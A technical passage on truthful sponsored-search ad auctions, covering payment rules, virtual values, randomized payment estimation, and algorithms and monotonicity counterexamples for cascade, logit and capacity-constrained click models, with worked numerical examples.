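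Halving D's weight doubles the bid at which each step in its click curve occurs, to 1.2, 7.5 and 10. At a bid of 4.5, D now appears below A, with 0.45 clicks, and its advertiser pays 1.2 × 0.45 = 0.54. Suppose instead that the auctioneer leaves D's weight alone and, because D's website is slow, adds a bonus of 0.18 to every page without D. D's first step moves from 0.6 to 1, its other steps don't move, and its advertiser's payment at 4.5 rises by the bonus, from 1.62 to 1.80.

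These rules also remain truthful when a bidder has several private values, one for each arrangement. Roberts' theorem shows that they are nearly the only truthful rules in that setting.

The auctioneer may set a fixed reserve price and ignore any ad whose bid is below it. This makes the list of allowed pages depend on the bids, but it does no harm, because a bidder below the reserve gets no clicks and so cannot lose any by raising its bid to the reserve. The price has to change along with the rule. With a reserve of 4, D's curve is zero below 4 and 0.81 just above it, so at a bid of 4.5 its advertiser owes 4 × 0.81 = 3.24. If the auctioneer kept the old charge of 1.62, an advertiser with a value of 3 would bid 4 and gain 3 × 0.81 − 1.62 = 0.81, while a truthful bid would gain it nothing.

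**Virtual values.** An auctioneer that wants revenue can use what it knows about how advertisers' values are distributed. Suppose each value is an independent draw, F(v) is the probability that a value is at most v, and f(v) is the density at v. The area formula says what each value pays. Giving more clicks to an advertiser with value v brings in v per click, but it also enlarges the area that every advertiser with a higher value gets to keep. Averaged over the distribution, the net revenue per click is the virtual value,

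φ(v) = v − (1 − F(v)) / f(v).

Expected revenue is therefore the expected sum of virtual value times clicks, and the auctioneer maximises it by choosing the page with the highest sum. Exact maximisation makes a bidder's clicks rise with its virtual value. For clicks to rise with the bid as well, the virtual value must not fall as the value rises, a condition economists call regularity. Some distributions violate it, such as those with two well-separated peaks.

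Suppose all four advertisers' values come from a uniform distribution between 0 and 6. Then the virtual value is φ(v) = 2v − 6, which is 2 for A, 4 for B and C, and 3 for D, whose value is 4.5. No ad with a value below 3 appears, so 3 acts as a reserve price. The page is still B, C, D, but D's first step moves from 0.6 to 3.3 while its second stays at 3.75. D's advertiser pays 3.3 × 0.45 + 3.75 × 0.36 = 2.835 instead of 1.62.

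Virtual values and weights work for the same reason. The auctioneer may replace each bid with any nondecreasing function of that bid, chosen before the auction. Raising a bid never lowers the resulting number, so by the two inequalities it never lowers the bidder's clicks.

### Estimating the area from one random bid

The area formula requires the whole click curve below the bid, which may have many steps. Balseiro and colleagues note that the curve can have exponentially many steps in a revenue-maximising auction with multinomial logit users. They approximate the area, which leaves bidders a small possible gain from misreporting.

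The auctioneer can avoid that gain by randomizing the payment. It draws a bid z uniformly between 0 and b, runs the rule again with z in place of b, and charges b × r(b) − b × r(z). The average of r(z) is the area under r from 0 to b, divided by b, so the expected payment is exactly b × r(b) minus that area, as required. Babaioff, Kleinberg and Slivkins (2010), in *Truthful Mechanisms with Implicit Payment Computation*, trace this method to *An Approximate Truthful Mechanism for Combinatorial Auctions with Single Parameter Agents* by Archer, Papadimitriou, Talwar and Tardos (2004).

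For D's advertiser, bidding 4.5, there are three possible charges.

| Random bid z | Probability | Click rate at z | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.6 | 0.133 | 0 | 3.645 |
| 0.6 to 3.75 | 0.7 | 0.45 | 1.62 |
| 3.75 to 4.5 | 0.167 | 0.81 | 0 |

The average is 1.62, which equals the middle charge only by coincidence. Because the click curve does not fall, the charge is never negative and never exceeds the advertiser's reported value for its clicks. So a truthful advertiser cannot lose money on any draw, and the auctioneer never has to pay an advertiser.

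This method needs one extra run of the rule for each ad shown. Gatti and Rocco use it for cascade auctions and bound the error over repeated auctions. With three ads shown and 10,000 auctions, their formula limits the error in each advertiser's average charge to about 1.5 percent of its reported value for its clicks, with 95 percent probability. For D's advertiser that is about 0.06 either way. Babaioff and colleagues also report a shortcut from Ilya Segal that needs only one extra run in total. The auctioneer picks one bidder at random, estimates that bidder's payment, and scales it up so that payments are correct on average.

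### Running the rule only once

Sometimes the auctioneer cannot run the rule even one extra time. If it learns click rates from earlier searches, the page it shows today depends partly on yesterday's clicks. To find out what an advertiser would have received with a lower bid, it would have to go back and show different pages to the same users.

Babaioff and colleagues found a way to compute payments using only the page the auctioneer actually shows. Their method works for every monotone rule and has one parameter, a small probability μ.

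1. For each bidder separately, the auctioneer keeps the bid b with probability 1 − μ. Otherwise it draws a lower bid z uniformly between 0 and b and treats z in the same way, keeping it with probability 1 − μ and drawing again below z if not.
2. It runs the rule once on the resulting bids and shows that page.
3. It charges each bidder b times its clicks. A bidder whose bid it lowered also receives a rebate of b times its clicks, divided by μ.

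Let R(b) be the bidder's expected clicks under this whole procedure. R never falls as b rises, because a higher b never leads to a lower final bid on the same random draws. Once the auctioneer has drawn z, it continues exactly as if the bidder had bid z, so the expected clicks are then R(z). Their average over z is the area under R from 0 to b, divided by b. The rebate is b/μ times the clicks and is paid with probability μ, so the expected rebate equals that area. The expected payment is therefore b × R(b) minus the area, as the theorem requires. The repeated draws in step 1 matter because altering bids changes the click curve, and the rebate has to match the altered curve.

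Individual payments vary widely. With μ = 0.1 and the other three bids held fixed for simplicity, D's advertiser pays 3.645 in 90 percent of searches, which is its entire reported value for 0.81 clicks. In most of the rest the auctioneer pays it either 18.2 or 32.8, depending on how far the bid fell. The average payment is 1.53, slightly below 1.62 because D sometimes loses clicks, but the standard deviation is about 7, compared with about 1 when using a separate random bid. A truthful advertiser still never loses money, since the charge cannot exceed b times its clicks, so the auctioneer carries the risk.

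A smaller μ disturbs the page less but makes the rebates larger. Babaioff and colleagues show that the procedure keeps at least a fraction 1 − μ/(2 − μ) of the welfare that the original rule guarantees, or 94.7 percent when μ = 0.1. Wilkens and Sivan proved that, in the worst case, no other single-run method that works for every monotone rule and leaves all bids unaltered with the same probability as this procedure has a smaller variance or a smaller largest payment, measured relative to the bid. Their proof requires that probability to be above 1/e, about 37 percent. With four bidders and μ = 0.1, it is 0.9 to the fourth power, or 66 percent.

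Wilkens and Sivan also built a single-run version of VCG for rules that are maximal in their range, which works even when bidders have several private values. The auctioneer leaves out each bidder with a small probability. Each bidder it keeps receives a payment equal to the others' welfare, and each bidder it leaves out is charged a large multiple of that welfare. If the probability is 0.1 and only D is at risk, D's advertiser receives 0.95 when its ad appears and pays 9 × 2.57 = 23.13 when it does not. The average charge is 1.458, which is 90 percent of 1.62, so the incentives are right. But an advertiser would probably not accept a bill for 23.13 on a search that did not show its ad, and the auctioneer could not collect it through a price per click.

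Gatti and Rocco tested the method of Babaioff and colleagues on synthetic auctions they generated from Yahoo bidding data. The average welfare loss was under 5 percent for μ up to 0.1 and at most 15 percent for μ up to 0.7. They recommended drawing a separate random bid for each ad, despite the extra runs, because the payments of the single-run method vary so much.

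## When can the best arrangement be computed?

The auctioneer has to find the best arrangement while the user waits for the page to load. With 1,000 ads and 10 slots there are about 10³⁰ possible pages, too many to check one by one. Each winner's VCG payment also requires a separate maximisation without that bidder, so a ten-slot page takes eleven maximisations.

Computer scientists usually count an algorithm as fast if it runs in polynomial time, meaning its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. A polynomial-time algorithm for an NP-hard problem would also give polynomial-time algorithms for a large class of other problems for which researchers have found none in decades. Whether the auctioneer has a fast exact algorithm depends on the click model.

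The separable model is the easiest, because sorting the ads by value per look, p × v, gives the best page. Farina and Gatti give a running time of about N log K steps for N ads and K slots, which is a few thousand steps for 1,000 ads and 10 slots.

### Ads that send readers away

Now give each ad its own continuation probability c, without position factors. The best order for a given set of ads follows from comparing neighbours. Suppose ads i and j stand next to each other, and let R be the welfare that the ads below them produce per reader who gets that far. Per reader who reaches the pair, welfare is

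- pᵢvᵢ + cᵢpⱼvⱼ + cᵢcⱼR with i on top
- pⱼvⱼ + cⱼpᵢvᵢ + cᵢcⱼR with j on top.

The same share of readers gets past the pair either way, so the last terms cancel. Ad i belongs on top if pᵢvᵢ(1 − cⱼ) is at least pⱼvⱼ(1 − cᵢ). Dividing both sides by (1 − cᵢ)(1 − cⱼ) gives the rule that Aggarwal and colleagues proved, which is to sort the ads by

p × v / (1 − c).

Since 1 − c is the share of readers who leave after the ad, the score is the value the ad earns per reader who leaves. In a first-click cascade, 1 − c equals p, so the score is v, and ranking ads by v gives the order in the running example.

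The rule gives the best order for a chosen set of ads, but it does not determine which ads to choose. Aggarwal and colleagues give an example with two slots and three ads. The ads have values per look of $1, $2 and $0.85 and continuation probabilities of 0.75, 0.2 and 0.8, so their scores are 4, 2.5 and 4.25. Showing the two ads with the highest scores yields only 0.85 + 0.8 × 1 = $1.65, while the best page shows the $1 ad and then the $2 ad and yields 1 + 0.75 × 2 = $2.50. If the page had a third slot, the $0.85 ad would go first, for a total of 0.85 + 0.8 × 2.5 = $2.85. That ad has the lowest value per look but keeps the most readers, so it is worth showing only if there is enough room below it for ads that earn more.

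A dynamic program, which solves small versions of a problem and builds up from them, makes the choice. The auctioneer sorts the ads by score. Let F(i, s) be the highest welfare per reader from ad i and the ads after it in the sorted list, with s slots left to fill. The auctioneer either skips ad i or puts it in the next slot, so

F(i, s) = the larger of F(i + 1, s) and pᵢvᵢ + cᵢ × F(i + 1, s − 1).

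In the running example with D's value at 4.5, the order is B, C, D, A, and the auctioneer fills in the table from the top row down.

| Ads to choose from | 1 slot left | 2 slots left | 3 slots left |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| D, A | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| C, D, A | 4.5 | 4.55 | 4.55 |
| B, C, D, A | 4.5 | 4.55 | 4.595 |

The last entry is 0.5 + 0.9 × 4.55 = 4.595, the welfare of the arrangement B, C, D. The table has N × K entries, or 10,000 for 1,000 ads and 10 slots, and computing each one takes one comparison.

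Aggarwal and colleagues also found a faster method for long lists of ads. In the running example, the best page contains D if there is one slot, B and D if there are two, and B, C and D if there are three. They prove that the best pages can always be nested in this way, so the auctioneer can start with an empty page and add one ad at a time. The welfare from inserting an ad at a given place is a linear function of the ad's value per look and its c. The auctioneer can plot each ad as a point with these two coordinates. The best ad to insert lies on the outer edge of these points, where a binary search finds it quickly. After the initial sort, this method takes about K² log² N steps instead of N × K.

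When an ad's bid rises under this model, exact maximisation never reduces its clicks. Aggarwal and colleagues prove that it also never moves the ad down the page, as advertisers are likely to expect.

### Adding position factors

The sorting rule no longer works if lower slots also get less attention regardless of what is above them. Let λ be the position factor of the lower of two neighbouring slots divided by that of the upper one. Repeating the comparison gives a score of p × v / (1 − λc). Because λ can differ between pairs of slots, the better order for two ads can depend on where they are on the page.

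When the two slots have equal position factors (λ = 1), ads A and B score 4 and 5, so B belongs on top. When the lower slot's factor is half the upper one's (λ = 0.5), they score 2.67 and 0.91, so A belongs on top. The order switches at λ ≈ 0.97, so a 4 percent drop in the position factor is enough to reverse it. If λ is the same between every two neighbouring slots, the auctioneer can replace c with λc and use the same dynamic program. Otherwise, there is no single order in which to process the ads.

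Nobody seems to have settled how hard this version is. Kempe and Mahdian asked in 2008 whether it was NP-hard. Farina and Gatti wrote in 2017 that most researchers believed it was hard but had no proof. Balseiro and colleagues still called the question open in 2025, and Jiang and colleagues' October 2026 comparison of cascade auctions lists only approximate auctions for this model. There is a hardness proof for a model with effects between particular pairs of ads, but that proof sets all position factors to one. As Gatti and Rocco point out, the cascade is easy to solve in that case, so the proof does not carry over.

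Kempe and Mahdian found a method that gets as close to the best welfare as the auctioneer likes in slightly more than polynomial time, which is also some evidence that the problem is not among the hardest.

In 2013, Gatti and Rocco developed the first exact algorithm designed for this model. This branch-and-bound method fills the slots from the top and abandons a partly filled page once it can rule out that the page leads to the best one. To do this, it calculates two upper limits on what the empty slots could add and uses the lower one. It gets one limit by assuming that the remaining ads drive no readers away, and the other by assuming that the position factors stop falling. Either assumption makes the rest of the page easy to solve.

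Suppose the three slots of the running example have position factors of 1, 0.5 and 0.25. A page with D on top is worth 4.5. With B on top, the page gets 0.5 from B, and 90 percent of readers go on. If no other ad drove readers away, D and A would be the best ads for the other two slots and would add 0.9 × (0.5 × 4.5 + 0.25 × 2) = 2.475. A page with B on top is therefore worth at most 2.975, which is less than 4.5, so the auctioneer can discard all such pages after one calculation. The auctioneer can discard pages with C on top in the same way, and also pages with A on top, since those are worth at most 3.19. This removes 18 of the 24 full pages.

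The limits do not always help this much. In the worst case the algorithm takes about N^K steps, or K times as many if it also computes VCG payments. Farina and Gatti say it was fast enough for live auctions only with 40 ads or fewer, while real auctions could have thousands.

### Colour coding

Farina and Gatti made larger auctions practical by combining two ideas. One is to delete ads that the best page never needs. An ad dominates another if putting it in the other's place higher up the page always raises welfare, for instance because it has both a higher value per look and a higher c. The auctioneer can delete any ad that at least K others dominate. In their tests on Yahoo bidding data, the number of ads left grew only with the logarithm of N.

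The other idea is colour coding, which Alon, Yuster and Zwick invented in 1994 for finding long paths in networks. Filling a page slot by slot is difficult because the algorithm has to keep track of which ads it has already used. Colour coding greatly reduces how much it has to store.

1. The auctioneer gives each ad one of K colours at random.
2. It considers only pages on which every ad has a different colour.
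3. It fills the page from the bottom. For each set of colours, it records the highest welfare per reader that ads of those colours can produce in the lowest slots. To add an ad on top, it takes the ad's value per look plus λc times the recorded welfare for the other colours.
4. It repeats the process with new random colours and keeps the best page it finds.

Ads with different colours must be different ads, so the algorithm can avoid repeating an ad by tracking only the colours used. With 2^K sets of colours, each round takes about 2^K × N steps. A round finds the best page if all the ads on that page have different colours. The chance of this is 6/27, or 22 percent, with three slots and about 1 in 2,756 with ten.

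Farina and Gatti repeat the process for e^K × ln 2 rounds, which guarantees at least a 50 percent chance of success. That is 103 rounds for five slots and about 15,000 for ten. The actual chance is higher. With ten slots, each round has a 1 in 2,756 chance of success, so at least one of the 15,000 rounds succeeds more than 99 percent of the time. A version without randomness always finds the best page but takes somewhat longer to run.

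In *Ad auctions and cascade model*, Farina and Gatti (2016) found the best arrangements in under a second in tests on the same Yahoo data, for auctions with up to 1,000 ads and 10 slots. In a later paper, however, they recommend the method for live auctions with at most five slots. The reported times are about a decade old. The rounds are independent, so an auctioneer with more processors can run them in parallel.

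If the auctioneer chooses the colours without looking at the bids, the rule is maximal in its range, so pivot payments keep truthful bidding dominant even if the rule misses the best page. The auctioneer may also stop early, as long as the number of rounds does not depend on the bids. Pruning, however, uses the bids. For example, if there are two slots and two red ads dominate a blue one, pruning deletes the blue ad, even though it can be on the best page with one ad of each colour. The list of possible pages then depends on the bids, and the proof of truthfulness no longer applies unless the auctioneer still finds the best page overall.

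### Multinomial logit users

For multinomial logit users, the order of the ads does not matter beyond the effect of each slot. Let wᵢⱼ be the odds of a click on ad i when it appears alone in slot j, and let xᵢⱼ be 1 if the ad is in that slot and 0 if not. Welfare is

Σ vᵢwᵢⱼxᵢⱼ / (1 + Σ wᵢⱼxᵢⱼ).

The x terms appear in both the numerator and the denominator, so this isn't a linear program, which is a problem with a linear objective and linear constraints that standard software solves quickly. Balseiro and colleagues turn it into one by changing variables. They let

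z = 1 / (1 + Σ wᵢⱼxᵢⱼ) and yᵢⱼ = z × xᵢⱼ.

Here z is the probability that the user clicks nothing, and wᵢⱼyᵢⱼ is the click rate of ad i in slot j. Welfare becomes Σ vᵢwᵢⱼyᵢⱼ, which is linear, as are the constraints.

- For each ad, the sum of its y terms over the slots is at most z, so it appears at most once.
- For each slot, the sum of the y terms over the ads is at most z, so it holds at most one ad.
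- All click rates and z add up to 1.

The auctioneer solves the program and divides y by z to get the arrangement. With A and B on the page, for example, z and both y terms are 9/19.

A linear program can return a fractional solution, such as half of A in one slot and half in another. This solution is an average of whole arrangements, and its welfare is a weighted average of theirs, so at least one of them is just as good. Jiang and colleagues use this argument for a similar program. Balseiro and colleagues reach the same conclusion by claiming that the welfare ratio is convex. That is not true in general, since w/(1 + w) is concave, but the conclusion still holds.

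Suppose A, B and C compete for two equally good slots. The best page shows A with either B or C and is worth 41/19, or about 2.16. If the auctioneer chooses B, the payments are as follows.

- **A** pays 10/11 − 5/19 = 0.646, because without it the page would show B and C and be worth 10/11. That comes to 1.36 per click.
- **B** pays 41/19 − 36/19 = 0.263, which is 5 per click, its full value, because C would be an identical replacement.

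Adding an ad to a logit page raises welfare only if the ad's value per click exceeds the page's welfare without it. An ad with a value per click of 2 would lower the welfare of the page with A and B, so the auctioneer should leave a third slot empty. In a cascade, adding an ad at the bottom never lowers welfare, so there is always a best page with every slot full.

There is a simpler method if each ad's odds are the product of a quality score and a slot score. Hummel and McAfee, in *Position Auctions with Externalities*, study a model of this kind with a parameter λ that measures how strongly the ads compete. (This is not the λ of the cascade.) They show that the best page ranks ads by

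quality × (value per click − λ × S),

where S is the welfare of the best page, apart from a constant factor. S is unknown at the start, so the algorithm takes a value that is too low and one that is too high and keeps halving the interval until both ends give the same ranking. Hummel and McAfee combine this with a version of second-price payments, but the ranking is exact, so VCG payments work as well.

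Finding the best set of ads can be hard even without order effects. In *Externalities in Online Advertising*, Mahdian describes a rational-choice model from joint work with Arpita Ghosh and David Kempe, where users have their own preferences over the ads and choose among those shown. In the most general case, even approximating the best set is hard. The problem becomes easy if preferences are single-peaked, meaning that the ads can be arranged on a scale, such as price, so that each user has a favourite point and likes ads less the further they are from it. VCG payments then give a truthful auction.

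### A click rate for every ad and position

When users follow the multinomial logit model, the best arrangement is no harder to compute if standalone click rates differ for every pair of ad and position, as they do in AI-generated text, because the linear program already allows such rates. When users follow the first-click cascade model, nobody knows of an exact algorithm that runs in polynomial time.

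Balseiro and colleagues assume that the auctioneer can rearrange the text, so it can show readers the ads in decreasing order of value per click. The hard part is deciding which ad goes with which position. For example, one ad might be worth 5 per click and another 4, with these standalone click rates.

| Ad | Position 1 | Position 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Worth 5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Worth 4 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

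If the ads did not affect each other, standard matching algorithms could quickly find the best arrangement. It would put the ad worth 5 in position 2 and the ad worth 4 in position 1, for a total of 0.5 × 5 + 0.8 × 4 = 5.7, compared with 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 4 = 4.9 for the reverse. But in a cascade where the more valuable ad comes first in both arrangements, the totals become 2.5 + 0.5 × 3.2 = 4.1 and 4.5 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 4.54, so the reverse is better.

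The change of variables from the logit model does not help because all the ads on a logit page share one denominator, while in a cascade each ad's click rate has a different product of terms for the ads above it. The dynamic program for ordinary cascades tracks only how many slots are left, but here it would have to track which ones. For m positions there are 2^m possible sets of free positions, so the program would take about N × m × 2^m steps. For 1,000 ads and 10 positions that is about 10 million, which is feasible, but each extra position more than doubles the number. An auctioneer that considers a position after every sentence of a long answer needs an approximation, and Jiang and colleagues have one that guarantees half of the best welfare.

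### Effects between particular ads

All the cascade models so far assume that an ad has the same effect on every ad below it. Gatti, Rocco and colleagues (2016) argue in *Towards Better Models of Externalities in Sponsored Search Auctions* that an ad for BMW probably takes more clicks from Mercedes than from Kia. In their model, the continuation probability depends on both the ad the user has just seen and the ad directly below it.

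Finding the best arrangement becomes much harder when the probability that a user continues from one ad to the next depends on both ads. Gatti and colleagues show this with a reduction from the longest path problem, which asks for the longest route through a network that visits no point twice. They turn each point into an ad whose value per click and standalone click rate are both 1, and provide as many slots as there are ads. The continuation probability from one ad to another is 1 if the network has a link in that direction, and 0 if not. Users therefore read down the page until there is no link from the current ad to the next, and the page's welfare is the number of ads they read. The ads that users read on the best page form a longest path in the network.

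Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any constant fraction of the longest path's length, and the same is now true of the best page's value. These results apply when the number of slots is not fixed. Gatti and colleagues note that the best page can be computed in polynomial time for a small fixed number of slots.

One truthful auction shows only the ad with the highest value per look and charges a second price. Each of the K ads on the best page contributes at most its own value per look, so this auction gets at least 1/K of the best welfare, or 10 percent with ten slots. An algorithm based on colour coding has a better guarantee, but it rounds the continuation probabilities, and in one example an ad loses clicks by bidding more. If each ad affects only a few slots below it, a truthful auction improves the 1/K guarantee by a factor of about half the logarithm of the number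 of ads.

The best page is easier to compute when the ads can be put in a fixed order such that no reader ever goes on from a later ad to an earlier one. A dynamic program then finds it in about K × N² steps, and VCG payments apply. Gatti and colleagues suggest that this condition describes markets with a few dominant firms and a clear hierarchy.

The auctioneer can also weaken the effects between ads by separating them. Gatti and colleagues consider a page on which a picture or other neutral content takes up a slot and restores the reader's attention. Even then, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee more than about 99.8 percent of the best welfare unless P = NP. But a simple truthful auction guarantees half of the best welfare. It sorts the ads by value per look and puts them in the odd-numbered slots, with neutral content in between.

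If ads had no effect on each other, the best page would fill every slot in order of value per look. At least half of its welfare would come from the odd slots, because each odd slot is worth at least as much as the one below it. The auction fills the odd slots with ads that are at least as valuable as those, so it gets at least half of that welfare. Because an ad's click rate depends only on its slot, a higher bid can never reduce its clicks.

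In 2011, Fotakis, Krysta and Telelis proposed a broader model in which an ad can raise or lower the click rates of other ads within a few slots above or below it. Gatti and colleagues consider this model too rich for tight results, and its main complexity results cover only ads that raise the click rates of those below them.

### Space on the page

Two papers from 2026 study limits that come from the layout of the page. *Online Advertising with Spatial Interactions* (2026) places ads at points in space instead of in a list. In one of its models, the effect on an ad depends on its nearest neighbour. The paper gives a constant-factor approximation when the values are public. For private values, it gives a monotone rule, and therefore a truthful auction, with an approximation factor that grows logarithmically. If every combination of ad and place is worth the same and the places lie on a flat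 page, a polynomial-time algorithm can get as close to the best arrangement as desired.

*Position Auctions with a Capacity Constraint* (Batziou, Birmpas and colleagues, 2026) studies auctions in which ads have different sizes and their total size is limited. Click rates depend only on the slot, so ads affect each other only by taking up room, but finding the best arrangement is still NP-hard. The proof converts the knapsack problem, which is to find the most valuable set of items that fits into a bag of limited capacity, into this one. Each item becomes an ad of the same size and value, and the slots' click rates are so close that the choice of slots changes the total value by less than 1. If the item values are whole numbers, the ads in the best arrangement must then be a solution to the knapsack problem.

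Sorting fails here even in small cases. Suppose the page has room for 10 units and the slots are nearly equal. One ad has size 6 and value 7, and two others each have size 5 and value 4. The first ad has the highest value per unit of size, but choosing it leaves no room for either of the others. The page is then worth 7, while showing the other two would make it worth 8.

Batziou and colleagues' auction starts from this kind of sorting, then reassigns ads when doing so raises welfare without exceeding the space limit. Their original algorithm was not monotone, so they changed its stopping condition. The auction randomly chooses between this procedure and showing only the most valuable ad. Both are truthful, so bidders have no reason to misreport even if they know which one the auctioneer will use. The expected welfare is at least a quarter of the best possible, and in some cases arbitrarily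 close to a quarter.

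## Where does monotonicity fail?

An approximation algorithm can guarantee a fixed share of the maximum welfare and still give an advertiser fewer clicks when it raises its bid. When this happens, no payment rule can make truthful bidding dominant. The problem has recurred in cascade models, where the first fast algorithms with good guarantees either were not monotone or came without a proof of monotonicity.

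### Ignoring the readers that ads drive away

Kempe and Mahdian's approximation for the cascade with position factors simplifies the problem by calculating welfare as if no ad drove readers away. It sums value per click × standalone click rate × position factor over the ads on the page, leaving out the continuation probabilities. To limit the error, it considers only pages on which at least half of the readers continue past all the ads above the last one.

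This guarantees a quarter of the best welfare, for the following reasons.

1. Take the best page and cut it just above the first ad that fewer than half of the readers would reach. If the ads below the cut stood at the top of the page instead, they would be worth more than twice as much. No page is worth more than the best one, so these ads account for less than half of its welfare.
2. The ads above the cut form a page that the rule considers. Its calculated welfare is at least its actual welfare, and so at least half of the best.
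3. The rule chooses the page with the highest calculated welfare, which is therefore also at least half of the best. At least half of the readers get through to every ad on that page, so its actual welfare is at least half of the calculated figure.

Without the continuation probabilities, the problem is a version of the knapsack problem in which each ad weighs log₂(1/c) and the ads above the last one may weigh at most 1 in total. A fast version of the algorithm rounds the weights and guarantees slightly less than a quarter.

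Kempe and Mahdian asked whether any payments could make their rule truthful. Gatti and Rocco used an auction with five ads and four slots, with position factors of 1, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.36, to show that none can.

| Ad | Value per click, v | Standalone click rate, p | Continuation probability, c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.9 |
| 4 | x | 0.2 | 1 |
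| 5 | 10 | 0.111 | 0.1 |

Ad 1 has weight 1, so only ad 4, which has weight 0, can appear with it above the last ad. Ad 5 drives away nine in ten readers and can only be placed last. When x is near 2.23, the choice is between two pages.

| Page | Calculated welfare | Ad 4's click rate in that calculation | Ad 4's actual click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1.5996 + 0.10x | 0.10 | 0.081 |
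| 1, 4, 5 | 1.555 + 0.12x | 0.12 | 0.060 |

The rule chooses the first page when x is below 2.23 and the second when it is above. On the second page, ad 4 moves up from slot 3 to slot 2, which has a higher position factor. But it now follows ad 1, after which half of the readers leave, whereas ads 2 and 3 together lost only 19 percent. Ad 4 therefore loses about a quarter of its clicks by bidding more. Actual welfare also falls from 1.67 to 1.41 at the switch, although the rule calculates about 1.82 for both pages.

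No discount can fix this, because one large enough to make an advertiser with a value of 2.4 bid truthfully would also tempt an advertiser with a value of 2 to bid 2.4. Gatti and Rocco add that the fast version also fails on a similar example.

### An order that depends on the bids

Gatti and Rocco then proposed a repaired rule that maximises actual welfare, including the continuation probabilities, over pages that meet two conditions. At least half of the readers must reach the last ad, as before, and all the ads except the last must be in decreasing order of p × v.

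The second condition makes the computation manageable. The algorithm tries each ad in the last place and sorts the others by p × v. It then goes down the sorted list building partial pages, and records each one's welfare, the slots it uses and the share of readers it keeps. If one partial page is at least as good as another on all three, the algorithm discards the other. The condition preserves the approximation guarantee because Kempe and Mahdian's rule ignores continuation probabilities and so already sorts the ads above the last one by p × v. The new rule therefore considers the page that their rule picks, and its own page is worth at least as much.

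In tests on synthetic auctions, the fast version of the repaired rule achieved on average at least 88 percent of the best possible welfare, even with ten slots. With 200 ads and ten slots, it took less than 0.4 seconds at all but the finest rounding. The exact algorithm could take more than 30 seconds with 100 ads.

The monotonicity proof for this rule assumes a fixed set of pages, but p × v includes the bid. The following counterexample is an original calculation. It has three slots, three ads and no position factors.

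| Ad | p × v | Continuation probability, c |
|---|---|---|
| b | 1 | 1 |
| a | x | 0.6 |
| d | 0.2 | 0.85 |

Let a's standalone click rate be 0.5, so that x = 1 corresponds to a bid of 2 per click.

| Page | Welfare | Allowed when x is just below 1? | Allowed when x is just above 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| b, a, d | 1.12 + x | yes | no |
| b, d, a | 1.2 + 0.85x | yes | yes |
| b, a | 1 + x | yes | yes |
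| a, b, d | 0.72 + x | no | yes |

Just below x = 1, the rule chooses b, a, d, which is worth about 2.12. Every reader sees a, because b drives nobody away. Just above x = 1, a has a higher p × v than b, so the rule can no longer place a between b and d. The best remaining page is b, d, a, which is worth about 2.05 and is allowed because the last ad is exempt from the ordering. Now d drives away 15 percent of readers before they reach a, so a's click rate falls from 0.5 to 0.425. It returns to 0.5 only when x passes 1.33 and the rule drops d from the page.

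The advertiser can profit from this by bidding below its value. Suppose a click is worth 2.2 to it and the auctioneer uses the area formula for payments, as Gatti and Rocco propose. A truthful bid gives the advertiser a surplus of 1.005 per search. If it bids 1.9 instead, it gets 0.5 clicks, pays 0.08, and has a surplus of 1.02.

The counterexample also works with position factors of 1, 0.99 and 0.98. The rule switches between the same two pages at the same bid, and a loses clicks again. This case matters because without position factors, the auctioneer could find the best page exactly with the dynamic program for ordinary cascades and would not need this rule.

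Later papers disagree about the status of the repaired rule. Farina and Gatti cited the rule's paper in 2017 but wrote that no approximation algorithm for this model was known to lead to a truthful auction, although Gatti was an author of both papers. The October 2026 comparison by Jiang and colleagues still lists the rule as monotone and truthful in expectation. The counterexample supports the 2017 statement. The rule gives advertisers a reason to bid untruthfully, and its guarantee of a quarter of the best welfare holds only if they bid truthfully.

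### Restricted welfare

The first-click cascade has no known fast exact algorithm when every ad has a separate click rate in each position, so Balseiro and colleagues replace welfare with a simpler quantity called restricted welfare. The auctioneer takes the ads on a page in decreasing order of value per click and gives each one its full standalone click rate until the rates add up to 1. An ad that would take the total above 1 gets only the remainder, and any ads after it get nothing. Restricted welfare is the sum of each ad's value per click times its restricted click rate.

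For example, suppose a page shows an ad worth 5 per click with a standalone click rate of 0.5, followed by an ad worth 4 with a rate of 0.8. The second ad gets a restricted rate of 0.5, because only 0.5 is left. Restricted welfare is then 2.5 + 2 = 4.5, while the page's actual welfare is 4.1.

Restricted welfare is never below actual welfare, because the most valuable ads come first and the restricted rates of any number of ads from the top add up to at least as much as their cascade rates. It is also at most four times actual welfare. If some ad brings the running total of restricted rates above 1/2, the ads down to and including that one account for at least half of restricted welfare, because the ads below have lower values and restricted rates that add up to less than 1/2. At least half of the readers reach each of these top ads, so each one's actual click rate is at least half its restricted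 rate. If the total never exceeds 1/2, the same argument covers the whole page. The page with the highest restricted welfare therefore has at least a quarter of the best actual welfare.

Finding that page is almost the known problem of matching ads to positions so that their standalone click rates add up to at most 1. The only difference is that one ad may have its rate cut. The algorithm of Balseiro and colleagues tries a range of cuts for each ad's rate and approximately solves the known problem each time. They could not prove that the result is monotone.

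Monotonicity can fail even when restricted welfare is maximised exactly rather than approximately. Jiang and colleagues show this with an example of three advertisers and three positions.

| Advertiser | Value per click | Click rate in position 1 | Click rate in position 2 | Click rate in position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| 3 | u | 0.60 | 0 | 0.90 |

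When advertiser 3 bids u = 0.4, the arrangement that maximizes restricted welfare puts advertisers 1, 2 and 3 in positions 1, 2 and 3. When it bids 0.6, the maximizing arrangement puts advertiser 1 in position 2, advertiser 2 in position 3 and advertiser 3 in position 1. In both cases, readers see the ads in order of value, so they see advertiser 3's ad last.

- In the first arrangement, the other two ads have restricted rates of 0.1 and 0.4, so advertiser 3 gets the remaining 0.5, and restricted welfare is 0.6 + 0.5u. Advertiser 3's actual click rate is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.486.
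- In the second, the other two have rates of 0.15 and 0.25, which leaves 0.6 for advertiser 3, and restricted welfare is 0.55 + 0.6u. Advertiser 3's actual click rate is 0.6 × 0.85 × 0.75 = 0.3825.

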